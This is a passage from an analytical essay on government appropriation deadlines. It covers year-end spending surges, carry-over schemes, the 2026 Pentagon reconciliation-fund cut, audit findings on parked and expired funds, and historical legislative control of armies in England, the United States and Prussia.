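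Fichtner and Albanese looked at all of September, but the worst purchases may come only in the last week. That cannot be the full explanation, because Liebman and Mahoney found moderately lower quality across the whole month. It may matter more that Fichtner and Albanese count every project equally, because a few very large failures produced much of the earlier gap. Both studies also depend on officers' ratings, which GAO has found unreliable. In a 2016 review of 25 defence programmes, it judged that the ratings understated the risk in 19.

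### Canada, Britain and the American states

Canada lets agencies carry over up to 5 per cent of their budget authority, but its year-end surge did not disappear. In 2012 the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, which oversees departmental spending, was still calling for an end to "March Madness". Candreva also notes that Hurley and colleagues found a final-month spike in Canadian defence spending.

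The 5 per cent limit is probably high enough to help. In Liebman and Mahoney's American data, agencies committed more in the last month than an even pace would imply, and the excess was roughly 3.6 per cent of all federal spending outside permanent programmes and interest. If Canada's surge is similar in size, a typical agency could carry all of it into the next year. Its managers may prefer not to, either because they expect to lose the money later or because they leave purchases until March.

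Britain's March surge also continued after the government introduced carry-over. Neither country's experience can establish whether carry-over reduces the surge, because the surge might have been larger without it. Governments with bad surges also have more reason to adopt carry-over, so a simple comparison of countries with and without it could make the rule look ineffective even if it helps.

Oklahoma and Washington state also allow some carry-over. Supporters often cite Oklahoma as a success, based on Douglas and Franklin's 2006 study, *Putting the Brakes on the Rush to Spend Down End-of-Year Balances*. Candreva objects that Oklahoma's agencies were carrying over cash to pay for commitments they had already made. Federal agencies can already do that. If Candreva is right, the Oklahoma case doesn't show what happens when agencies can use old money for new commitments.

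Congress can also extend the life of one sum at a time. In a request published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, the Pentagon asked Congress to cancel and reappropriate $1.2 billion for Iron Beam, an Israeli laser defence system. The money would expire on 30 September 2026, and talks with Israel were still going on. Under this procedure, an agency must explain each balance before it can keep it. But officials cannot count on Congress agreeing, so they have little reason to save in advance.

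### Do legislatures leave savings alone?

Carry-over encourages saving only if agencies trust the legislature not to take the savings back. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn gave the Justice Department reason to doubt this by attacking it for rolling balances over "instead of returning this unneeded and unspent money to the taxpayers". The department's Working Capital Fund survived, and the transfer authority was still in the 2011 edition of the federal code. One line of a later apportionment record, on OpenOMB's *Working Capital Fund* page, lists $296 million brought forward. These records don't show whether Congress gave the department smaller appropriations because of the fund.

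Britain's End-Year Flexibility scheme, which began in 1998, let departments build up entitlements from their underspending and draw on them later. The Treasury broke that promise in its 2010 spending review, when the deficit was very high, by abolishing the scheme and cancelling the accumulated entitlements. Only departments that had saved, rather than spending everything each March, lost money. Under the replacement, Budget Exchange, a department can give up an expected underspend before the year ends and receive the same amount the next year, within a limit.

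A year before the British decision, Ian Lienert and Gösta Ljungman had urged governments to limit carry-over strictly, in guidance for the International Monetary Fund. Under a low ceiling, an agency that has reached its limit again loses whatever it does not spend. But a low ceiling also makes it easier to keep the promise that agencies may spend what they carry over. Departments with large reserves can all draw on them in the same year, and a treasury short of money will then be tempted to cancel the reserves.

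Congress has also cut budgets for underspending where agencies could not carry any money over. For past underspending, it took $1.085 billion from the 2019 defence operating accounts and $301 million from military personnel accounts. The cut to the operating accounts was more than the department typically left uncommitted in them at the deadline. Smaller cuts for expected underspending brought the total to $1.65 billion.

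Candreva doubts that Congress treats unspent money as unneeded, because Congress listed these cuts separately from cuts for unjustified growth. The distinction matters little to a manager, who ends up with less money either way. The cuts suggest that Congress might respond similarly if an agency openly carried a balance into the next year.

Candreva's main objection to carry-over is that it would give Congress an exact figure for the next cut. A budget sets out what a year's planned work will cost, so a balance at the end shows either that the sum was too large or that the work did not get done. Candreva adds a legal difficulty. An agency would have two appropriations available for the same purpose at the same time, and cautious lawyers would restrict use of the older one. The Justice Department's arrangement largely avoids that problem by moving old money into a separate fund with its own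 list of permitted uses.

An agency's leaders can make a similar promise to the units below them. The Army News Service's *End-of-Year ‘Use It or Lose It’ Budget Mindset to Get Tossed* (2016) announced a policy under which the Army would no longer cut a unit's budget solely because the unit had underspent. Headquarters would first ask why. For example, an infantry unit might have missed its training because it spent two months fighting forest fires, and would need the full amount the next year. Lieutenant General Tom Spoehr, who led the change, said that such cuts were uncommon but that soldiers throughout the Army expected them.

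Between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, the Army left only 0.26 per cent of its operating money uncommitted at the deadline, almost the same share as the Navy. This figure cannot show whether units believed the promise, because headquarters can give money that one unit returns in July to another that can use it by September. The Army would therefore commit nearly all its money even if the policy worked perfectly.

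### A partial deadline: the 8.3 per cent cut

An automatic cut took 8.3 per cent of whatever Pentagon money from the 2025 reconciliation law the department had not committed by 1 October 2026, a much milder penalty for delay than expiry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026), such a cut must fall equally on every programme within an affected account, so the department could not protect the programmes it preferred.

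The cut also recurs at the same rate every fiscal year through 2031, according to OMB's *FY 2027 BBEDCA Sequestration* (2026). If it applied to the remaining balance each October, money that the Pentagon held until the last year allowed, which ends in September 2029, would be cut three times and lose about 23 per cent.

The Pentagon at first planned to commit the money over more than one year. Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill* (2026) reports that the White House had expected to use about $113.3 billion in fiscal 2026 and the rest later. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in July of "problematic delays" in releasing the money through the end of 2025. By March, all but $1.3 billion had reached the armed services and their programme managers, according to Defense One's *Record-smashing $1.5-trillion spending proposal will fund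 only the ‘most essential things’* (2026).

By late April the Pentagon had committed only $26 billion of roughly $152 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon races to spend $152B reconciliation pot* (2026). That left $126 billion, so about $10.5 billion was at stake. An early count after the deadline, relayed in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), put the total committed at $142 billion.

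On 28 October, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, estimated that it had committed $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion, in a statement reprinted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding* (2026). That 97.5 per cent is well above the 90 per cent reported on the last day of the fiscal year. The cut on the remaining $3.9 billion would be about $0.3 billion.

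| Date in 2026 | Not yet committed | Cut at 8.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | $126 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 21 July | More than $75 billion | More than $6.2 billion |
| Early October, first count | About $10 billion | About $0.9 billion |
| 28 October, department's estimate | $3.9 billion | $0.3 billion |

The department committed about $2.6 billion a month until late April, then about $24.5 billion a month until the deadline. The 97.5 per cent it committed is close to the 99.6 per cent it typically commits from annual operating accounts, where it stands to lose everything that is left. The threat of losing a twelfth of the money seems to have worked almost as well as the threat of losing all of it.

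But much of the rush would have happened anyway, because the money arrived late and the original plan already called for committing $113.3 billion by the end of September. The cut can explain at most the roughly $35 billion that the department committed beyond that plan, and officials may also have committed some of that early for military or political reasons. The comptroller, Jules Hurst, presented the "record-high execution rate" as an achievement in itself, and an organization that judges itself by the share of its money it has committed will hurry even without a penalty.

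Committing that extra $35 billion in time saved the department about $2.9 billion. Waiting would still have left it with 91.7 cents of every dollar, so hurrying was worthwhile for the department only if it raised prices by no more than about 9 per cent. Taxpayers would accept only a much smaller increase, because money cut from the department's budget goes towards reducing the deficit, while money overpaid to a contractor is lost to the public.

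After talking to Congress, the department held back part of the money for its Office of Strategic Capital, its Defense Innovation Unit and its Economic Defense Unit, to keep investment options open for the next year. The group of defence bodies outside the three military departments left $2.9 billion uncommitted, about three-quarters of the total. If unspent money expired in full, they would have lost all of it by waiting. A partial cut gives an agency a reason to hurry routine purchases but still lets it save money for something clearly better later.

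Multi-year money also weakens the legislature's annual review. At a Senate hearing in April, Senator Angus King complained that the new law had created a two-part budget, with one part "essentially a slush fund", according to Breaking Defense. The law set only broad purposes for some of the money, and the Pentagon did not have to return the next year to ask for the rest.

### Limits on late spending

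A legislature can also keep the annual deadline but limit how much agencies commit shortly before it. Congress, for example, requires the Defense Department to commit 80 per cent of its money before August. Candreva reports this requirement but doesn't estimate its effect, and it could just move part of the rush from September to July.

Late budgets make the limit harder to meet. From fiscal 1971 to 2020, Congress passed the annual defence appropriation late four times out of five, by an average of 68 days. Such a delay leaves less than eight months between the full appropriation and the end of July. In fiscal 2013 the department waited 176 days, which left about four months. Temporary funding lets existing work continue in the meantime, but the department generally cannot sign contracts for new projects.

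The limit can also restrict units that could not have committed the money earlier because they had not yet received it. Candreva explains that military managers seldom get an official reserve, so each level of command quietly keeps some money back for emergencies. If five levels each hold back 3 per cent, only 86 per cent of the money reaches the unit at the bottom. Superiors release the rest late in the year, when they feel safe, and it tends to go to whoever can spend it fastest.

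Candreva would replace these hidden reserves with a single central one and release more money early. This would require commanders to trust headquarters to help them in an emergency, and they now hold money back because they lack that trust. But the proposal addresses a cause of late spending that agency-wide carry-over would not, since each level would still want its own reserve.

Another of Candreva's proposals would let agencies commit slightly more than their appropriation. If an agency normally commits 99 per cent by the deadline and ends up at 97 per cent after deobligations, it could commit up to about 102 per cent and usually still finish within the law. It would then lose less money to cancelled orders and cautious estimates. In an unusual year, when few contracts cost less than expected, it would overspend. Candreva would have Congress refuse to cover the shortfall, to discourage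 agencies from taking too much risk.

The 80 per cent rule, Baumann's proposed charge on late spending and the 8.3 per cent cut all penalize agencies for waiting to spend. The cut, however, does not penalize September spending, only the money left afterwards. A legislature worried about hasty purchases should prefer a charge that begins well before the deadline, because a penalty on the balance alone encourages agencies to rush to spend it.

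### Rewards for returning money

The Army's 2016 policy also promised rewards for good stewardship. Its directive, as Candreva quotes it, told commanders to let organizations keep their savings and redirect them to approved priorities. Candreva thinks this is a mistake, because an organization that has done its work for less has shown that it does not need the difference, and the Army's most urgent unmet need is probably somewhere else. Candreva would reward the commander but move the money to where the Army needs it more.

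Rewarding individuals avoids giving money to an office that has no use for it. Fichtner and Michel proposed cash for federal employees who identify waste. This is narrower than Khalil and colleagues' bonus for unspent money, because the employee has to identify a specific expense the agency could do without. None of these proposals comes with results from an agency that tried it.

The main danger of any bonus for unspent money is that managers will pad their budget requests. According to Candreva, managers throughout the defence budget already ask for 105 per cent of what they need because they expect a 5 per cent cut and assume that everyone else is padding too. If officials could earn a bonus on whatever they returned, a manager who needed 100 could ask for 105, return 5 and collect the bonus. The legislature would then be paying for the return of money it should never have appropriated.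 Paying bonuses only for documented savings reduces the problem but gives auditors more work.

### What a fair trial would need

No government chose at random which agencies would get carry-over, so all these comparisons mix the effect of the rule with the reasons for adopting it. Fichtner and Michel have also recommended a pilot programme of limited carry-over. It would be more informative than any existing case if Congress invited agencies to apply and picked among the applicants by lottery. The winners and losers would be equally keen on carry-over, so later differences between them would probably come from the rule.

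Such a trial would have to run for several years, because a handful of large contracts can change an agency's September spending. It should also track the prices agencies pay for similar goods, how often they later cancel orders, and the size of their next appropriations, which would show whether Congress had quietly deducted the savings. If Congress promised to leave balances alone only during the trial, agencies might save more than under a permanent rule they trusted less.

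A pilot with a low carry-over limit would reveal little about the effects of large reserves. If the limit were 5 per cent of the annual budget, an agency could carry over about 18 days of spending, which is useful in an emergency but not enough to operate without the next annual vote. An agency that saved 5 per cent every year, with no ceiling on the total, would have a full year's budget in reserve after twenty years.

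## Legal and audit records: how agencies keep resources after the deadline

For about 35 years, American agencies could draw on old appropriations long after the money had expired, through a set of accounts that Congress abolished in 1990. These accounts gave agencies a reserve without any official carry-over rule. Agencies have since kept resources past the deadline in other ways, many of them lawful.

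### The M accounts

Under the old law, an expired appropriation stayed separate from other years' appropriations for only two years. After that, as GAO explains in a legal decision, the uncommitted balance went into a pool called merged surplus authority, along with leftovers from every earlier year's appropriation for the same purpose. Money that agencies had committed but not yet paid went into a matching pool, the M account.

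Agencies could use either pool to pay old bills and cover increases in the cost of old contracts, but not to make new purchases. Because the money no longer belonged to a particular year, they could use one year's leftover funds to cover an overrun on another year's contract.

The armed services' M accounts grew from $2.7 billion in 1980 to $18.8 billion in 1990, and their merged surplus grew from $5.2 billion to $27 billion, according to GAO's *Expired Appropriations* (1991). GAO's *The Government's Use of 'M' and Merged Surplus Accounts* (1990) reports 1,362 payments of $500,000 or more in fiscal 1989 alone, totaling $8.1 billion.

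M accounts could also hold money for debts that no longer existed. Suppose an office recorded $10 million for a contract and the final bill came to $8 million. If nobody removed the other $2 million, the office could release it years later to pay for an overrun somewhere else. Congress therefore ordered the Defense Department to audit its M accounts. GAO's *Financial Management* (1993) reports that the department's inspector general checked a sample of $5.2 billion and found valid obligations for only $2.9 billion. From this the inspector general estimated that about $8 billion (plus or minus $2.2 billion), half of the money in the accounts sampled, had no valid obligation behind it. Some of that money was left over from finished contracts, and some lacked the paperwork to show whether the obligation was valid.

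The 1990 law cancelled the merged surplus within a month and gave agencies until September 1993 to draw down the M accounts. It also set the current five-year limit on expired accounts. Before the cancellation took effect, agencies could move money out of the merged surplus to cover old commitments they had failed to record.

The Air Force moved $649 million to make its headquarters ledgers agree with its bases' ledgers, which had diverged over some 30 years, without finding out which were right. GAO concluded that it should not have done this. Officials who faced losing the money had claimed it before determining whether they needed it, much as offices do when the fiscal year ends in September. Even so, the reform removed most of the reserve. The seven agencies that GAO reviewed kept $3.4 billion of merged surplus and gave up $40.5 billion.

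### Money parked with another agency

An agency can also try to keep money past the deadline by sending it to another agency beforehand. GovWorks, an office in the Interior Department, bought goods and services for other agencies. The Defense Department sent it money with a purchase request, and when GovWorks accepted, Defense recorded the whole sum as an obligation. If the request was vague enough, Defense officials could decide later what they wanted, a practice auditors call parking.

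The order for "equipment" that GAO rejected in 2007 was a case of parking. GAO's *Expired Funds and Interagency Agreements between GovWorks and the Department of Defense* (2007) traces the money through four contracts. GovWorks paid for one, for $108,196 of computer hardware, partly with money that had expired more than 50 months earlier. It had added some of the older money itself, apparently without asking. It paid for another, for $3.9 million of telecommunications support, from 17 purchase requests, including one for network printer support.

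GAO found the requests behind three of the contracts too vague to commit any money. The fourth request was specific enough because it named a printer model, but GovWorks took almost 17 months to buy the printers, and by then the money had been expired for 11 months. Because office printers are quick to buy, GAO decided that these met a need of the later year. The department had to charge all four contracts to fiscal 2005 money and report a violation of the Antideficiency Act if it did not have enough of that money.

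A similar arrangement can be lawful. Under the Economy Act, the general statute on orders between agencies, the buyer must take back any money the supplier has not used or committed by the deadline. GovWorks operated under a separate law without that requirement, so it could keep money for a specific order into the next year for a reasonable time. GAO's *Review of the Air Force Practice of Contracting* (1984) also found nothing unlawful in the Air Force's practice of ordering research studies through the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department before year-end.

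Neither side had much reason to refuse a doubtful order. GovWorks could keep its fees indefinitely, and it charged 4 per cent of each contract, which would be about $156,000 on the telecommunications deal. The Pentagon's comptroller told staff in 2003 to "resist the misguided desire to bank government funds", and the comptroller's office repeated the warning in 2005. The department did not stop paying GovWorks in advance until 2007, when it also demanded the return of larger sums that GovWorks had not yet put on contract.

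Candreva describes a smaller, routine version inside the military. When two organizations settle an order near the end of the year, the buyer often lets the supplier spend the small amount of money left over, although a strict reading of the law requires the supplier to return it.

### Revolving funds

A revolving fund can turn its customers' annual money into money with no deadline. A military unit pays a repair workshop from an appropriation that is about to expire, and the workshop's fund can spend the income in a later year. Customers therefore have a reason to place orders in September for work that the workshop cannot start until much later.

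In the early 1980s, GAO visited six of the industrial funds that financed Defense Department workshops. The six funds had $192.5 million of work paid for from annual operating money. GAO's *Improper Use of Industrial Funds by Defense Extended the Life of Appropriations* (1984) found that customers and funds had improperly carried $35.7 million of it, almost a fifth, from fiscal 1982 into fiscal 1983. Army rules required work to begin within 90 days of an order, and GAO treated a longer wait as unreasonable. According to GAO's letter to the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, which requested the study, the committee was concerned that officials were using the funds' flexibility to escape congressional control.

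A fund can also build up a reserve by charging customers more than its work costs. OpenOMB's *Operation and Maintenance, Army* lists a transfer of $400 million in fiscal 2025 from the Defense Working Capital Fund to the Army's annual operating account, for use in the last quarter. The money was customer income that the fund had not committed and that had not lapsed at the annual deadline. Congress had authorized such transfers, and the sum was less than 1 per cent of the account's $57.4 billion appropriation.

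### Money with a later deadline, or none

Congress itself makes the largest exceptions by giving agencies multi-year or no-year money. OMB's *Balances of Budget Authority* (2026) explains that each Congress should pay the full cost of the large projects it approves. If it funded only the first year's work, later Congresses would have to fund the rest or waste the money already spent. The drawback is that agencies hold large uncommitted balances for years.

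Agencies do not seem to use more of their money when they have longer to spend it. GAO's *Federal Budget*, a 2021 study of cancelled balances, found that how long the money was available made no difference to the share agencies lost.

Congress has also partly restored the option it removed in 1990. The Justice Department has had the power to move expired money into its Working Capital Fund since 1991. Under U.S. Code's *Nonrecurring expenses fund* (2020), the Department of Health and Human Services may move its expired balances into a fund that stays available until spent, if it does so within five years and uses the money for capital purchases. According to HHS's *Nonrecurring Expenses Fund*, this covers appropriations from fiscal 2008 onwards.

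Other departments now have similar funds. *Title 7, §2250b* of the U.S. Code lets the Agriculture Department use its fund for buildings and computers, but only with OMB's approval and 15 days' notice to the appropriations committees. *Title 42, §3539a* sets up a fund for the housing department. Commerce Department officials planned to move $75 million of expired census money into a similar fund and later raised the transfer to $99.7 million, according to OpenOMB's *Nonrecurring Expenses Fund* page for that department.

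The health department could not keep everything it saved. OpenOMB's *Nonrecurring Expenses Fund* page, apparently for fiscal 2026, shows $2.67 billion of expected transfers into the fund and a permanent reduction of $1.83 billion, so Congress took back an amount equal to about two-thirds of the new savings. This is the commitment problem that Liebman and Mahoney described. The department still had $1.32 billion to use, more than half of it set aside for fiscal 2027 and later.

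### Fees and other income

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires agencies to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury as soon as practicable, unless another statute allows them to keep it. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* describes the purpose as ensuring "that agencies remain dependent on Congress for budget authority".

Several statutes let agencies keep money after the deadline. OMB expected the account for immigration application fees to hold about $4 billion of uncommitted money at the end of fiscal 2026. It expected the Treasury's fund for forfeited property to hold another $4 billion and the Justice Department's equivalent to hold $2 billion.

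The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, receives no appropriation. Its money comes from fees and assessments on banks and from interest on government securities. It keeps unspent money to protect against swings in its income or costs, and has two reserves in case it has to take over failed banks. These savings make sense for a bank supervisor, which would otherwise have the least money when banks were in trouble. Because the office does not rely on appropriations, Congress cannot restrain it by declining to renew its budget, and would have to change the law on its fees or spending.

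Congress can let an agency have dedicated income and still cap how much the agency commits each year, as the appropriations committees have typically done with highway money. Some armies have gone beyond charging fees to running their own businesses.

### Stocks and equipment

An agency can use expiring funds to buy goods that it keeps after the deadline. The bona fide needs rule forbids excessive stockpiling but still gives officials considerable discretion, as the Capitol's purchases of masks and tests showed.

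Military units order spare parts and other supplies from stock funds, which are revolving funds that buy goods and resell them. In the 1980s, GAO recommended new controls to stop the armed services from backdating these orders to make them look as if they were placed before the deadline. The Defense Department did not adopt the controls, arguing that clearer guidance and better enforcement of its existing rules would be enough. In 1987, GAO reported that the department had improperly used $563 million from its M accounts for stock fund obligations.

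Officials may also spend money meant for productive equipment on something less useful. GAO found that the Pentagon's industrial funds were spending some of the money from their machinery modernization programme on furniture and other low-priority items. Congress responded by moving the programme's funding from operating to procurement accounts, starting in fiscal 1990.

These cases show that officials broke the rules on stocks and equipment, but not how much useful stock agencies had at any time. The Army hospitals' early buying of medicines gives a better idea of ordinary stockpiling.

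### Long contracts

A long contract can commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. To prevent this, the law generally requires an agency to record the whole cost against funds available when it signs. A ten-year lease at $10 million a year would take $100 million out of the current budget, which few agencies could afford.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, avoided this for 20 years by recording its rent one year at a time. In July 2010 it signed a ten-year lease for extra headquarters space. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011) found that the SEC expected to owe at least $371.7 million under the contract but had recorded only $180,000. A speaker in the Congressional Record (2025) said that the lease covered 900,000 square feet and that the SEC's inspector general thought the agency had overestimated its needs.

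After GAO's decision, the SEC (2012) told Congress that it still owed $810.2 million on 17 leases. That was 68 per cent of its 2011 budget, and roughly what it spent on enforcement, examinations and two other main programmes combined. If a later Congress had cut the SEC's budget, the rent would still have been due, so the cut would have fallen mainly on the agency's work.

The SEC's lawyers believed that a 1990 statute allowed it to record its leases year by year, and the agency's appropriations had no expiry date, so it was not trying to beat a deadline. But an agency that wanted to protect itself from future cuts could use the same method. GAO later found that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, had also failed to record its leases properly.

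The SEC agreed to leave new leases to the General Services Administration, the government's central property agency, which the law allows to record rent year by year. That made the accounting lawful, but a long lease arranged this way still commits money from later budgets.

### How much agencies carry forward

Federal agencies ended fiscal 2025 with $2.4 trillion in unexpired, uncommitted budget authority that they could carry into the next year. That is about a hundred times the average amount that GAO found agencies lost to cancellation each year.

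| Uncommitted balances at the end of fiscal 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Insurance and other financial reserves | 845 |
| Programmes funded by dedicated taxes or receipts | 401 |
| Construction, procurement and research with long lead times | 393 |
| Working capital, mainly of revolving funds | 93 |
| Advance funding for large benefit programmes | 28 |
| All other programmes | 645 |
| Total | 2,404 |

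Officials could use very little of the balances in the first two rows as they like. The reserves include $254 billion of standby support for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the Treasury may never have to provide. More than two-thirds of the dedicated money, $287 billion, belongs to the fund for foreign governments' purchases of American weapons. The balances of highway programmes are only permission to make commitments, not cash.

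The $93 billion of working capital is closer to an agency's own reserve, though working capital funds need part of it to cover the work they do before customers pay them. The long-lead row includes $137 billion for Pentagon procurement and $60 billion for Pentagon research and development. Congress chose to let the Pentagon carry that money forward, and restricts what the Pentagon may buy with it.

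### When a deadline limits accumulation

Suppose an agency has 15 to spare each year after doing everything the legislature wants. If it could keep that money, it would hold 150 after ten years, ignoring interest.

If the money expires, the agency can spend it on equipment just before each deadline. Suppose it buys 15 worth of equipment each year, and the equipment loses 20 per cent of its value annually. The first purchase is worth 12 after a year, and the second brings the total to 27. The total grows towards 75, the level at which the annual loss of value equals the 15 spent each year. After ten years the agency has equipment worth 67, less than half of what it would have had in cash.

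Now suppose the equipment earns an income of 5 per cent of its value each year, for example because the agency rents it to others, and the agency may keep the income and buy more equipment with it. The stock then shrinks by only 15 per cent a year before new purchases, and the ceiling rises to 15/0.15 = 100. In general,

ceiling = yearly spare money / (rate of wear − rate of retained earnings).

At earnings of 20 per cent or more, the formula no longer applies and there is no ceiling.

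| What the agency keeps | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 75 | 150 | 300 | None |
| Equipment that earns nothing | 50 | 67 | 74 | 75 |
| Equipment that earns 5% | 56 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| Equipment that earns 20% | 75 | 150 | 300 | None |
| Equipment that earns 25% | 83 | 189 | 496 | None |

Expiry therefore limits accumulation only while the agency's assets wear out faster than they earn. When the two rates are equal, at 20 per cent, the agency does as well as if it had kept the cash. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act matters as much as the deadline, because it bars agencies from keeping what they earn unless a special statute allows it.

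The ceiling also depends heavily on what the agency buys. If it buys buildings that lose 3 per cent of their value a year, the ceiling is 500. After ten years it would have 131, not far short of the 150 it could have saved in cash. Land may not wear out at all. American agencies already commit a good deal to new construction in the last week of the fiscal year, so durable assets are a realistic way to use leftover money. An agency can also make equipment last longer by charging repairs to its ordinary budget. If repairs halve the rate of wear to 10 per cent, the ceiling for equipment doubles to 150.

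The example assumes that spare money stays at 15. If a budget-maximizing agency persuades the legislature to provide twice as much, every ceiling doubles. Buying equipment may help the agency win a larger appropriation, since new machines need operators, fuel and storage. If each 100 of equipment brings in another 5 of spare money a year this way, the ceiling is 100, the same as with earnings of 5 per cent, but the agency would not need permission to keep fees.

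Equipment is still less useful than cash of the same value. An agency cannot pay wages with trucks during a funding gap, and if it sells them, the proceeds generally go to the Treasury. Expiry can therefore make an agency less independent even when it barely reduces the value of what the agency owns.

### What auditors miss

Auditors checked only a small part of the money that agencies might have kept past the year-end deadline. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2007, six outside agencies made about 91,000 purchases worth $12 billion for the Pentagon. Auditors reviewed 658 of them, worth $1.3 billion, and identified 493 potential violations involving $518.5 million, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Summary Report on Potential Antideficiency Act Violations* (2008).

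Applying the same rate to all $12 billion would give a poor estimate (about $4.8 billion), because the auditors used their own judgement to choose at least some of the purchases and several audits concentrated on the last quarter of the fiscal year, when parking is most likely. The number of violations also differs from the number of bad purchases, because one purchase can involve several violations. One audit of the Interior Department reported 336 potential violations after reviewing only 93 contract actions and obligations. In some cases the Pentagon had used the wrong kind of money rather than money from the wrong year.

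Congress had required these audits by law. Without them, most of the transactions would probably never have been discovered, and staff had little reason to fear discovery. Pentagon officials maintained throughout the review that the department had no authority to discipline employees for breaking the bona fide needs rule. The inspector general asked for a statute granting that authority, but the comptroller's office offered only to request a new internal policy.

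Auditors also have no violation to report when an agency lawfully keeps resources past the deadline by putting money into a building it could plausibly use or a fund that Congress created for that purpose. Even large balances can go unrecorded. When the government abolished merged surplus authority in 1990, Treasury officials could not say how much it had cancelled in total, because for many years they had kept no record of the amounts in the accounts.

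## Case histories: conflicts over annual funding, above all for armies

Auditors can show that an agency kept money that should have lapsed, but they cannot force the agency to return it. This problem is most severe with armies, because they have the means to resist. Whether an army obeys a refusal of funds depends on who holds the cash, whom the army must pay to keep operating, and who can enforce the refusal.

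### England after 1689

Charles II kept about 5,000 regular soldiers in peacetime on his own authority. James II raised the number to 30,000 and paid them from his civil list, the crown's income for running the royal government. Parliament had granted James most of his income for life, so it had no regular funding vote to withhold. The troop figures come from *The Federalist 26*, which Alexander Hamilton published in December 1787 to win support for the proposed American constitution.

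After the revolution of 1688 drove James out, the Bill of Rights made it unlawful to keep an army in England in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament was also less generous to the new king, William III. It granted him the customs duties for only four years at first and voted the army's money year by year.

Parliament controlled military discipline in a similar way. In the spring of 1689, soldiers loyal to James mutinied. English law did not let officers court-martial soldiers at home in peacetime, so Parliament passed a Mutiny Act that allowed it for mutiny and desertion. The act ran only from 12 April to 10 November. Parliament renewed it, usually for a year at a time, until 1879, and British law on military discipline still needs Parliament's yearly approval.

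Parliament's control of money restrained the army more than the Mutiny Act did. Parliament let the Act lapse from 1698 to 1702, and the army carried on without it. But after peace with France in 1697, the House of Commons agreed to pay for only 7,000 soldiers in England. William wanted many more, yet he disbanded most of a wartime army of over 80,000 and sent his Dutch guards home. The war had left him in debt, and he could not pay soldiers or lenders for long without new taxes from Parliament.

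### The American two-year limit

The US Constitution lets Congress "raise and support Armies" but limits each appropriation for them to two years. When the Constitutional Convention debated the clause in 1787, Elbridge Gerry objected that one year should be enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 2*, Roger Sherman replied that two years matched the term of the House of Representatives, and that Congress might not be in session when a one-year grant ran out.

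The clause limits Congress as well as the president. In *Federalist 24*, Hamilton called it "an important qualification even of the legislative discretion". Congress can fund most agencies permanently, but not an army.

In *The Federalist 26*, Hamilton compared the two-year limit on army funding with the declarations of Pennsylvania and North Carolina that standing armies "ought not" to exist in peacetime. He argued that a legislature that felt threatened would ignore such a ban. A rule requiring a vote every two years was easier to keep and would give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public. An army large enough to threaten the country's liberty would take years to build, so a plot to create one would have to stay hidden through several elections.

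Hamilton also answered the objection that a president with a large enough army could use it to seize resources and do without Congress. He argued that the president would have no excuse for raising such an army in peacetime. If a war made one necessary, that was a calamity with "neither preventative nor cure". This is a large concession, because countries usually build their largest armies during wars. The limit on army funding works by stopping an army from becoming too powerful for Congress to refuse it money, and offers little help once it has.

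It also does not stop a legislature that wants a large army from funding one. The United States has kept a large army since the Second World War, and Congress has openly voted to pay for it.

### How the limit became narrower

In 1904 the executive branch had to decide whether the army could agree to pay patent royalties on guns if the payments might last longer than two years. Solicitor General Henry Hoyt concluded that it could, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024). He read the clause's two-year limit as applying to money to raise and support an army in a strict sense, but not to money to arm and equip it. In 1948 the Attorney General relied on this opinion to allow longer funding for military aircraft. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

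Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* makes a strong historical case against Hoyt's three-page opinion. Early Congresses paid for soldiers, cannons, clothing and horses in the same short-term acts, and Hoyt cited neither those acts nor any dictionary of the period. In 1941, critics in Congress also secured a two-year limit on parts of the Lend-Lease Act, which supplied weapons to American allies.

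Even on Hoyt's reading, the limit covers soldiers' pay. An army can therefore have several years of funding for tanks and still need a new vote to pay the crews. This is a serious constraint as long as the army depends on people who expect regular wages and the government does not spend tank money on pay.

The 2025 reconciliation law weakened the limit further by giving the Pentagon $156 billion, most of it available for four years. By a rough estimate in Just Security, the share of military funding that meets the original two-year limit fell from 83 to 68 per cent. Applying the limit to equipment again would cost up to $20.3 billion a year, or about 2.4 per cent of defence spending, because contractors would charge more to cover the risk of Congress not renewing their funding.

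A bill before Congress in 2026 would have a larger effect, because it would fund agencies automatically whenever their appropriations lapsed, in 14-day periods that renew until Congress acts. This would raise the reversion level, the budget that applies without a new agreement, from almost nothing to roughly the existing budget. Lawrence, Nevitt and Powell (2026) argue in *Shutdown Reform's Constitutional Blind Spot* that the bill would be unconstitutional for the army because the funding could continue for decades without another vote.

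GAO took the opposite view in the 1980s, reasoning that each automatic renewal would count as a new appropriation. Lawrence and colleagues reply that later Supreme Court decisions rule out this reading, since only an act passed by both houses and presented to the president can appropriate money. They have the better argument, because renewal without a vote spares Congress the decision that Hamilton thought the clause would force it to make. They suggest leaving the army out of the bill, but ending the automatic funding itself after two years should also meet their objection.

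### Prussia, 1862 to 1866

In 1860 the Prussian government asked parliament for money to increase the yearly intake of recruits from about 40,000 to 63,000, and wanted them to serve for three years. The liberal majority in the lower house preferred two years and a larger role for the citizen reserve. As a compromise, the house voted extra money for one year at a time, in 1860 and 1861. The government used this temporary money to create permanent regiments, with officers and flags, which would be much harder for parliament to abolish than to prevent.

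In September 1862 Prussia's lower house removed the cost of the new regiments from the budget by 308 votes to 11. King Wilhelm I considered abdicating but instead appointed Otto von Bismarck to lead the government. The constitution required the king and both houses to agree on a budget every year, but it had no rule for what would happen if they failed. Bismarck argued that the state could not stop, so the king had to fill this gap and keep governing.

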